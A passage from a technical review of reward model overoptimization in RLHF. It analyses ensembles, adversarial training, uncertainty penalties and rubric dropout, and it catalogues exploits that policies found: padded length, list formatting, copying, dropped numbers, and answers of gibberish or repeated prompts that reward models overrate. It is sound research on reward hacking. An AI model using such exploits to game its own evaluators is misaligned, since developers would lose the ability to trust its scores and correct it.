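
σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, and p is the probability that a given answer suits a given prompt.

The part with K is the earlier bell-curve limit on proxy gain, applied to gold reward. Even a perfect evaluator can't exceed it. The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In this model their labels carry no information about any other answer, so an answer that nobody compared has average expected reward. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt, and the best of m independent draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. This limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, including a reward model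 far better than today's.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that nearly reaches it. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which takes M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The best of √M draws is lower than the best of M by a factor of only about √2 when M is large, because log √M is half of log M.

The proof's assumptions don't match the experiment very well. It assumes gold rewards follow a bell curve, but in four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, they were skewed toward low scores. Very good answers were probably rarer than a bell curve implies, which would lower the ceiling.

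A larger mismatch concerns answers that nobody compared. In the theoretical model, an evaluator learns nothing about them, whereas a neural reward model is useful because it generalizes to new text. In the experiment, the test prompts and the answers to them were new. If each text counted as a separate answer, as a literal reading of the theoretical model requires, the predicted gain would be zero. The model can apply only if an "answer" means a kind of answer that recurs across prompts, with p describing how often it is relevant. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. They don't estimate it, so the theory predicts the general shape of the curve but not its height, which is why they fitted a free constant and a free slope.

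### How slowly the ceiling rises

The experiment's largest dataset has 500 times as many comparisons as its smallest. The effect of this increase on the ceiling depends on p. Heights are in standard deviations of gold reward, and KL is not limited.

| p | Ceiling at M = 600 | Ceiling at M = 300,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | 5.16 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 4.69 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 2.26 | 4.17 | 1.84 |
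| 0.005 | 1.97 | 4.00 | 2.03 |

Increasing the data 500-fold raises the attainable reward by roughly 33% to 100%. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it by a further 21% for p = 1 and 33% for p = 0.005.

A developer must also search harder to benefit from the extra data. The data limit equals the KL limit when K = ln(1 + 2pM), which for best-of-n means n ≈ 2.7(1 + 2pM). For p = 0.005, this n is 18 with 600 comparisons and about 8,200 with 300,000. Using 500 times as many comparisons therefore requires about 450 times as many samples per prompt, while the ceiling only doubles.

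This raises a problem for the measured peaks. At n = 8,192, the largest n tested, the KL is 8.0 nats, so the KL limit is 4.00 standard deviations. At M = 300,000, the data would support more than 4.00 standard deviations in the first three rows of the table, so the best n would lie outside the tested range. With p = 0.01, for example, the best n would be about 16,000. The theory places all the peaks within the tested range only if p is about 0.005 or smaller.

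Aouad and colleagues plot the peak heights but do not state the n at which each peak occurs. If the curves for the largest datasets were still rising at n = 8,192, the last few heights are lower bounds. Growth in peak height would then appear to slow partly because the search stopped there, which would favor √(ln M) over ln M in the comparison of fits. Extending the search to 60,000 samples per prompt for the three or four largest datasets would show whether this happened.

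Whatever the exact law, more data raised the best gold reward found within 8,192 samples. This is good evidence that the peak rose wherever the smaller dataset's curve had already peaked. The measurements don't provide stretch factors, because calculating those requires the peak locations.

### Larger policies

A larger policy might find an evaluator's mistakes sooner and so undo some of the benefit of hardening the evaluator. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. With each reward model, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which reflects how much the policy has exploited the evaluator, was also almost the same.

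The 6B policy performed better overall but gained less between its starting point and its peak, because it began with better answers and had less room to improve. Peak height as defined here would therefore make the larger policy look worse.

Raychev and colleagues got a different result with a 4B Thinking judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 8B policy peaked around step 130, with the highest peak of the four. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies did better. The 8B policy's early peak could mean that it exploited the Thinking judge sooner, or only that it moved further with each step. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy had instead moved less at any given step, but they used a different training algorithm and only two policy sizes. Reliable KL measurements for the DPO runs would distinguish between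 these explanations.

### Fresh comparisons in several rounds

A developer can also spend a labelling budget in stages, collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model before training the policy further. Gao and colleagues derived the formula given earlier for k equal rounds, which multiplies both the location and the height of the peak by k.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, a single run peaks at d = 20.1 with a gain of 5.0. Four rounds peak at d = 80.3 with a gain of 20.1, because each round repeats the single run's climb with a new reward model. Even if the total distance stays at 20.1, splitting it into four rounds adds b d ln 4, or 7.0, and brings the gain to 12.0.

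The formula adds up each round's distance because d grew roughly in proportion to training steps. It also assumes that every round has as much room for improvement as the first, which is doubtful.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round they collected gold labels for pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, far more than is usual in this literature.

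In their most successful version, Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original weights. Gold reward at a given KL improved with every round, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. After the first round, gold reward fell below its starting value once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, though some overoptimization remained. The curves are comparable because every round started from the same policy, and they suggest a higher peak as well as a gentler decline. However, the improvements shrank after about three rounds, whereas the formula adds the same gain each time.

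Part of this improvement comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But when Wolf and colleagues kept the number of comparisons constant, using either only the newest 1,000 or a mixture of old and new ones, the fourth round was still much better than the first. So labels on the optimized policy's own answers help even when the total doesn't grow. Using all the comparisons worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Aouad and colleagues' limit does not cover this procedure, because it assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any information about rewards, and here the earlier labels influence which answers get compared later.

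These runs don't test the formula because they restart the policy each round, while in the formula every round continues from where the last one stopped. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous policy, with comparisons drawn equally from all rounds, but this version performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much optimization.

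That failure does not quite refute the formula either. The formula gives the full benefit when the developer stops each round at its peak, but Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps, which took the first policy well past its peak. A proper test would continue from the previous policy but stop each round at its highest gold reward, then check whether the next round adds as much as the last.

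## What do ensembles do to the curve?

An ensemble of reward models usually raises the peak of gold reward and delays the decline. Its gain over a single reward model is much smaller at the peak than at the end of a long run, and it gives little protection against mistakes that all its members make.

### Combining the scores

Written as formulas for the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models, the three rules that Coste and colleagues compared are:

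- mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- worst case: min(r₁, …, r_k)
- uncertainty-weighted: r̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

In the last rule, the variance grows with the square of the score scale, so the same λ penalizes reward models more heavily when their scores are more spread out.

Suppose five models give an answer the same score, and the policy then finds a change that raises one model's score by t. The mean rises by t/5, however large t is, while the worst-case score stays the same. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score changes by 0.2t − 0.08t², which peaks at 0.125 and is negative once t exceeds 2.5. An exploit that raises only one model's score therefore gains almost nothing under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules.

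When the errors are ordinary noise, taking the minimum of the models' scores selects less efficiently than taking the mean. If gold reward has variance 1 and each of five models adds an independent normal error with variance 1, the error variance is 0.2 for the mean and 0.45 for the minimum. Selection efficiency is 0.91 for the mean, 0.83 for the minimum and 0.71 for a single model. This fits the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues, in which the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one task.

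Combining scores also requires the members to share a zero point on every prompt, but the Bradley-Terry loss leaves that zero point arbitrary. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', the minimum always comes from that member, so the ensemble acts as a single reward model on that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every member toward the same zero.

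### Best-of-n with five reward models

In their main experiments, Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. One version of the experiment used its labels unchanged, and another flipped 25% of them.

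With clean labels, gold reward did not decline under any of the three rules, and at n = 12,500 the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single model's. With flipped labels, their advantage was up to about 75%, and gold reward declined under the mean but not under the two cautious rules. According to the paper's abstract, cautious scoring "practically eliminates overoptimization".

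These curves stop at 8.4 nats, so they show only that any decline starts later than that. With clean labels this is weak evidence of robustness, because Coste and colleagues struggled to produce a decline within their sampling budget even with single models. The result with flipped labels is more informative, because single models and the mean did decline within the same range. The cautious rules must have moved the peak outward or removed it, but the curves end too early to show which.

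The 30% advantage is better evidence about the height of the peak than the 75% one. With clean labels, the single models had hardly declined by n = 12,500, so their final reward was close to the highest they had reached. An ensemble that only delayed the decline, without changing the peak, could not have finished 30% higher. But the ensemble could have climbed faster toward the same peak by averaging away random error. In the earlier toy example, averaging five models raised the gain from best-of-100 by 25% without correcting any exploit. The mean's success with clean labels also suggests that caution did not produce the advantage there.

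The 75% figure includes the single models' decline and is a percentage of their final reward, which flipped labels had lowered. Win rates changed much less. Answers chosen by the uncertainty-weighted rule beat those chosen by a single model on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped ones. Answers chosen by the mean won on 57.8% with flipped labels, even though the mean had started to decline.

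The single-model curve is an average of five curves, which makes the ensembles look slightly better than they are. If curves peak at different values of n, the peak of their average is lower than the average of their peaks. The individual models did differ, as the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization while others with lower losses did.

### Reinforcement learning with five reward models

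Under PPO without a drift penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline over 3,000 steps but did not remove it. With a penalty of β = 0.01, they showed no decline and no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, β = 0.2, to prevent the decline, and it lost a good deal of reward.

Preventing the decline in gold reward with a single reward model did not produce a better policy. With flipped labels, single models achieved their highest final reward at a penalty of 0.01, although they still overoptimized. At a penalty of 0.2, gold reward did not decline but ended lower, so the penalty must have stopped the policy well short of the peak.

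Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With flipped labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving toward answers that only some of the models overrated. But low variance doesn't show that the members are right, because they may all overrate the same answers.

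Many of the paper's comparisons are bar charts of gold reward at the end of a fixed training budget, so the apparent benefit of ensembling depends on when training stopped. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, for example, the gap between ensembles and single models was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000.

The longest runs used flipped labels and lasted 10,000 steps. Gold reward stayed high in the ensemble runs, and Coste and colleagues infer that performance will stay close to optimal "no matter how far the model is optimized". But these runs kept the KL penalty of 0.01, so KL divergence may have leveled off while training continued. Their standard PPO settings also lower the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value on a cosine schedule, so the policy changes more slowly late in training.

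Something other than the KL penalty may have limited how far the policy moved. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the earlier formula puts the stopping point at 12.5 nats for β = 0.2 but at 5,000 nats for β = 0.01. The claim about unlimited optimization requires that the KL divergence kept growing through the extra 7,000 steps. If it had already leveled off, the curve is censored, and its long flat end doesn't show what happens under further optimization.

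This experiment comes closest to comparing peaks in reinforcement learning in a set of runs that use the best penalty for each scoring rule. With flipped labels, the uncertainty-weighted policy won 63.0% of comparisons with single-model policies, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. But the single-model policies had already passed their peaks, so the win rate against their best checkpoints would probably have been lower. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a delay in reinforcement learning and weaker evidence for a higher peak.

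### Peak heights across penalty strengths

Eisenstein and colleagues report numbers that show peak heights. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tune ensemble combines five reward models from the same pretraining run, like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, while a pretrain ensemble combines one from each of the five runs.

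They then trained policies with PPO at several penalty strengths, for 20,000 steps each, and scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences. The table shows the highest average score at any penalty strength, for ensembles that use the mean of their members' scores. An asterisk marks a score from the weakest penalty tested, so the true peak may be higher.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
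|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Helpful dialogue, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20* | 2.29* |
| Helpful dialogue, 3B | 2.32 | 2.56* | 2.65* |
| Summaries, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Summaries, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04* |
| Summaries, 3B | 1.73* | 2.36* | 2.37* |

In the first five rows, the single model's score had begun to fall within the range of penalties tested, and both ensembles scored higher than its peak. This is direct evidence that ensembling raised the peak, although the difference is tiny for summaries with the smallest reward models. In the last row, even the single model was still improving at the weakest penalty, so its peak is unknown. The scores have no confidence intervals, and the single-model column again averages over individual models.

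These results don't include the initial policy's score, so the lift factor can't be calculated exactly, but it can be bounded. For helpful dialogue with the 220M models, the single-model policy under the strongest penalty scored 0.64. If training improved the policy even under this penalty, the initial score was below 0.64, and the pretrain ensemble's lift factor is between 1 and 1.4.

The same row shows how much comparing policies after their peaks can exaggerate the ensemble's benefit. At the weakest penalty tested for these reward models, the single-model policy had fallen to −0.35 and the pretrain-ensemble policy to 1.22, a gap of 1.57. Their peaks differ by only 0.32, so most of that gap comes from the ensemble policy declining less after its peak.

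Best-of-n gave smaller differences. With 64 samples per prompt and 3B reward models, summaries chosen by the pretrain ensemble beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the initial policy, so these figures compare early points on the curves.

Pretrain ensembles do better because their members share fewer errors than models that differ only in fine-tuning seed. The 3B summary models all had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, the gain as scored by models from other pretraining runs was only 76% of the gain by its own scores, compared with 89% for models from the same run. Two models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared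 a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not.

### Exploits that every member rewards

Even pretrain ensembles left some exploits untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked simple features of the answers during reinforcement learning, using 770M reward models.

- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
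- In summaries of Reddit posts, length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- In news summaries trained for factual accuracy, answers became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The preference data only partly explain these changes. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and reinforcement learning amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. But the data show no preference for lists, which appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers.

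Members agree on these exploits because the policy moves far from the training data. Their disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers in that data, where small differences between the members produce different scores. Far from the data, all the members may extrapolate a learned association in the same direction. The policy can then get a high score from all of them, and neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance corrects it.

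The evidence for lists is less complete than for the other exploits. Only three of the five members produced policies with about 50% lists when used alone, and the ensemble in this test used the mean. A worst-case rule might have discouraged lists if the other two members did not reward them. Lists are also not necessarily worse answers, so the feature counts measure how far the policy drifted from the data but not how much quality it lost.

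### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues present ensembles as effective against overoptimization, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that they mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. The best-of-n results do not conflict, because neither paper reports a decline in true reward with cautious scoring. The papers disagree about reinforcement learning, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in their experimental designs.

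The two studies differ partly in their labels. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model and flipped some at random, which adds noise but doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements, in which biases such as a mild preference for length can push every ensemble member in the same direction.

The optimization also differed. Coste and colleagues combined their ensembles with a penalty and mostly stopped training after 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength, and the results for their small fine-tune ensembles declined sharply under weak penalties. For helpful dialogue, the 220M fine-tune ensemble's result fell from 1.50 to 0.04 when the penalty dropped from 0.05 to 0.025. These penalties can't be compared directly with the 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, because a penalty's effect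 depends on the scale of the reward scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues examined the text as well as the scores. Coste and colleagues describe their cautious policies' answers as strong, but their published samples show that a flat gold curve does not guarantee good writing. One uncertainty-weighted answer about cloud computing repeats four times that users can access their data quickly, then breaks off mid-sentence. It is still better than the single-model answer to the same prompt, and a few samples can't establish how common such repetition was.

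Both sets of results are consistent with a higher, later peak followed by a smaller decline. They do not support the claim that a policy can optimize against an ensemble indefinitely.

### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced both by giving one network three final scoring layers, or heads, and taking the lowest of the three scores. Using the minimum is essential because each head is a linear function of the same internal features, so the mean of the three would be another linear head and could not behave differently from a single reward model.

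Ahmed and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 15 epochs of PPO, averaging over three seeds. The multi-head model reached gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models, without the rise and fall that a single model produced. This supports using the multi-head model, which takes less compute, as a substitute for a full ensemble. It doesn't show whether the peak was higher, because they describe the shapes of the curves without reporting their heights. Because the heads share one network, they should also have more errors in common than separately trained models.

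Weight averaging takes even less compute, because only the merged network has to run. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from a shared pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and averaged their parameters. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough that averaging their weights still produces a good model. Because it needs this shared starting point, the method can't use the separate pretraining runs that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their most diverse ensembles.

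Averaging the weights of several reward models can reduce the effect of wrong labels. A reward model can fit a mislabeled comparison only by memorizing it, and each training run does so with different changes to the weights. Averaging the weights tends to cancel these changes, whereas averaging the scores preserves the error because every model in the ensemble has memorized the same wrong label.

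In summarization experiments, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging more reward models (2, then 6, then 10) improved the control reward, their name for the judge's score, and delayed its collapse but did not prevent it. They are therefore claiming a higher peak as well as a later one, and the height does not depend on their use of training steps as the axis. Their headline figure, a 79.4% win rate over a policy trained with a single reward model, is weaker evidence about peaks because it depends on which checkpoints they compared.

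Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the diversity inside one model. They copy certain layers of a language model eight times, train the copies on preference data with different inputs routed to different copies, and then merge them into an ordinary network by a weighted average. One copy processes every input and has a fixed weight in the average, 0.75 by default.

Fu and Xue's gold scores start at zero for the initial policy, so the heights of the curves are comparable. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the gold score under the ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. Under the merged model, it rose higher and declined after its peak, but was still well above the ordinary model's after 3,000 steps. Fu and Xue also report that versions trained with four or six specialized copies active at a time generally scored higher during training than conventional ensembles and weight-averaged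 models. The peak therefore rose, at least as measured by a gold model trained on the same preference data as the evaluators.

A separate comparison of final policies, judged by OpenAI's small language model GPT-4.1 nano, gives a reason for caution. The four-copy version lost to the mean ensemble in 17.1% of comparisons and won in 11.8%, with the rest ties. The six-copy version won narrowly.

Fu and Xue's test of the fixed weight also shows that the evaluator with the highest peak does not always produce the best final policy. A weight of 0.75 produced the highest gold score at any point in training, but the score then declined, and a weight of 0.5 had the highest score at step 3,000.

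### Uncertainty without an ensemble

Ensembles use disagreement to detect unfamiliar answers, but a single reward model can also be used to detect them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so the method, called caution, subtracts the prediction error from the reward. This works like uncertainty weighting, with prediction error in place of variance.

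They applied it to best-of-n with up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct, so they needed no gold model. They trained the predictor only on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest percentage accuracy at any n, followed by the percentage accuracy at n = 512.

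| Task | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points and final accuracy by 9.6 points. About two thirds of the final advantage therefore comes from avoiding the decline. The 95% confidence intervals for the peaks do not overlap. On the other two tasks, the combined score also had the higher peak, but the intervals overlap.

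Much of the improvement from the penalty may come from relying less on a poor reward model, rather than from making that model more robust. As the last column shows, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward score had a higher peak than the reward model on every task, and it also did better than the combination on the two harder tasks.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version whose predictor learned a random network's features instead of the reward model's. This version reduced the decline but slightly lowered the peak. At a mixing weight of 0.8, where 1 would ignore the reward model, final accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.2% to 74.9%, while peak accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. The fall is small, but the peak dropped with every increase in the weight, reaching 77.0% at a weight of 1.

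## What do adversarial training, regularization and altered rubrics do to the curve?

Adversarial training, regularization and altered rubrics usually delay and reduce the fall in gold reward, but they raise its peak only a little, if at all. Almost all the evidence comes from plots against training steps or epochs. Several papers report only scores from late in training, which a higher peak or a slower decline would explain equally well.

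### Training on the evaluator's own mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to find answers that a reward model overrates. The search requires two reward models, which in their gold-and-proxy experiment learned from the same comparisons in a different order. The adversary is a policy that uses reinforcement learning to maximize

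R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other one, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other model earns 21, while an answer that scores 2 on both earns −18. The adversary also pays a large penalty when the target's score is below the average for the initial policy's answers to that prompt. Without this penalty, the search never succeeded.

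Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one, as the loser, with an above-average answer from the initial policy, as the winner, so nobody has to label anything. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and search it for further mistakes. After two rounds, they found no more.

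Uncertainty-weighted ensembles also use disagreement, but they penalize it on every answer. In the gold-and-proxy experiment, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and gold reward among the initial policy's answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the adversary's answers (−0.70). Strong disagreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is bad, while mild disagreement is mostly noise. The method still misses any mistake that both reward models make.

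The search also worked on large published reward models, with a different reward model in the second role. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. These exploits rarely worked on other models.

### Three times as many steps

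Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long reward hacking takes to appear. This measures the delay but not how high true reward peaks.

Bukharin and colleagues ran a gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter reward models and policies. They plotted gold reward against training steps, using three random seeds. With an ordinary reward model, gold reward peaked after about 50 steps and then fell. Adversarial training nearly removed this decline, but they acknowledge that it improved the best policy only slightly.

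The claim about longer training comes from a second experiment, in which the reward models learned from real preference data and other models judged the policy's answers to 128 new prompts. With adversarial training, the policy stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps. This compares where the two curves return to zero, not where they peak. In the two forms that Gao and colleagues fitted, a curve returns to zero at a fixed multiple of the distance at which it peaks. If both policies moved equally far per step, the result would therefore mean a stretch factor of 2 to 3.

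If the coefficient a stayed the same, a stretch that large would also raise the peak substantially. A small improvement in the best policy suggests something closer to a pure stretch, which delays the peak without raising it. The comparison is indirect because the delay and the peak height come from different experiments.

Adversarial training may raise the peak so little because the adversary finds much worse answers than an ordinary policy does. Bukharin and colleagues counted how often an answer scored above average on the proxy but about two standard deviations below average on the gold model. The adversary produced such an answer for every test prompt. An ordinary policy trained for 150 steps, three times the best length, produced one for 1.3% of them. The ordinary policy's answers were often good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Correcting the reward model's extreme mistakes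 would do little for a policy near its peak, because that policy doesn't yet produce the answers that expose them.

Two rounds of adversarial training triple the compute for the whole procedure, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs resemble one another.

### Random losers and merged layers

A method called RRM gets losing answers more easily, by taking them from the rest of the dataset. It pairs an answer to one prompt with random answers to other prompts, which teaches the reward model that a good answer has to fit its prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor, though training against it was less stable than against their own reward model. They compare the two mainly on stability, so RRM's effect on the peak remains unclear.

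Fu and Xue's method merges specialized copies of a network's layers, which also acts as a regularizer because averaging can temper extreme parameter values. They tested this by training policies for 3,000 steps against merged and unmerged versions of the same reward model. With six copies active at a time, gold reward peaked higher under the merged version but then declined. Under the unmerged version, it generally kept rising until training ended, so it might have passed the merged version's peak with more training. With four active copies, gold reward reached high levels sooner under the merged version and then held fairly steady.

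### Dropping rubric criteria

Yang and colleagues start from a rubric with about 30 criteria per prompt. At each training step they ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares 16 answers to the same prompt, so all 16 are scored on the same reduced rubric. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so this dropout requires no extra grading.

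On average, this doesn't change which answers the evaluator prefers. If each criterion has probability f of being absent, an answer's expected lead over its group is 1 − f times its lead on the full rubric, and GRPO removes such constant factors when it standardizes rewards. Any effect must come from the randomness, whose variance is

f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and δ_k is the answer's lead over its group on that criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 1.5, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal for tricks that satisfy one heavily weighted criterion than for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

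Noise of this kind may not raise the peak, since random noise in the earlier toy model only delayed the decline.

### Peak and late scores under dropout

Yang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes on medical and science prompts and tested them on separate benchmarks. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table shows each run's highest gold reward over 600 steps and its average over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

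| Task and policy size | Peak: no dropout | Peak: 30% | Peak: 50% | Late: no dropout | Late: 30% | Late: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
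| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

On the medical task, dropout raised the peak by an average of 0.2 points and the late score by 1.4. On the science task, it raised the peak by 1.5 and the late score by 4.4. Most of the benefit appears after the peak. The science peaks may be slightly higher, but each is the maximum of about 30 noisy measurements from a single run.

Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on the 4B medical task with the same settings. One run had a late score of 26.2, which is the figure in the table, and the other had 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. Noise alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the largest late gain on the medical task. The late gains of 6 to 7 points on the 8B science task are harder to attribute to chance.

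In the 8B science runs, gold reward peaked near step 200 with or without dropout, so the stretch factor in training steps is about 1. By step 600, it had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The dropout run was then 7.4 points higher, with 5.1 points due to its smaller fall and 2.3 to its higher peak. Gao and colleagues' fitted forms can't describe this pattern.

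Other changes to the rubric had the same kind of effect. On the 8B medical task, the peak stayed between 30.6% and 31.5% for dropout rates from 20% to 60%, while the late score varied more, from 27.7% to 30.1%. POW3R does nearly the opposite of dropout by giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers. Its peak of 31.0% was close to the baseline's, but its late score of 27.0% was the lowest of any run.

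Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If three criteria express the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout treats them as a unit and removes them together half the time. It improved late scores over ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical task and is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. In the other pair of runs on that task, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

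### Does dropout only postpone the collapse?

To test whether dropout only delays the decline, Yang and colleagues continued the 8B runs from about 1.3 passes through the training prompts to two. The policy trained with dropout stayed ahead. This doesn't rule out a delay, since a policy that declines more slowly stays ahead for as long as both are declining.

A better test compares the policies at equal levels of overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. If dropout only slowed the policy down, gold reward at a given level of overclaiming would be the same with or without it. On the medical task, at 40% overclaiming, gold reward was 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with it. On the science task, at 35% overclaiming, it was 50.8% without dropout and 52.5% with it.

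The policies therefore don't seem to follow quite the same path. But the science advantage is only 1.7 points at equal overclaiming, compared with 7.0 points over the same late training steps. Most of the 7.0-point advantage comes from overclaiming less by a given step, which is what a delay would produce. The medical advantage of 2.8 points is no larger than the difference between repeated runs.

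Slower learning could cause such a delay, but the reward on the training prompts' full rubrics was about the same with and without dropout, which is evidence against that explanation. However, that reward was already above 94% in the late 8B runs, which left little room for a difference.

### Several scores instead of one

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) changes both the evaluator and the way training responds to it. The evaluator compares answers along several dimensions instead of giving each a single score. It represents each answer by three arrows, each in its own plane. Within a plane, one answer beats another if its arrow is less than half a turn ahead of the other's. If three answers have arrows at 240°, 120° and 0° in the same plane, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Human preferences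 sometimes contain such cycles, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the evaluator compares them in each of three planes. The algorithm rescales the results so that every plane has the same spread, then adds them up. This keeps an exploit that produces enormous scores in one plane from dominating the total.

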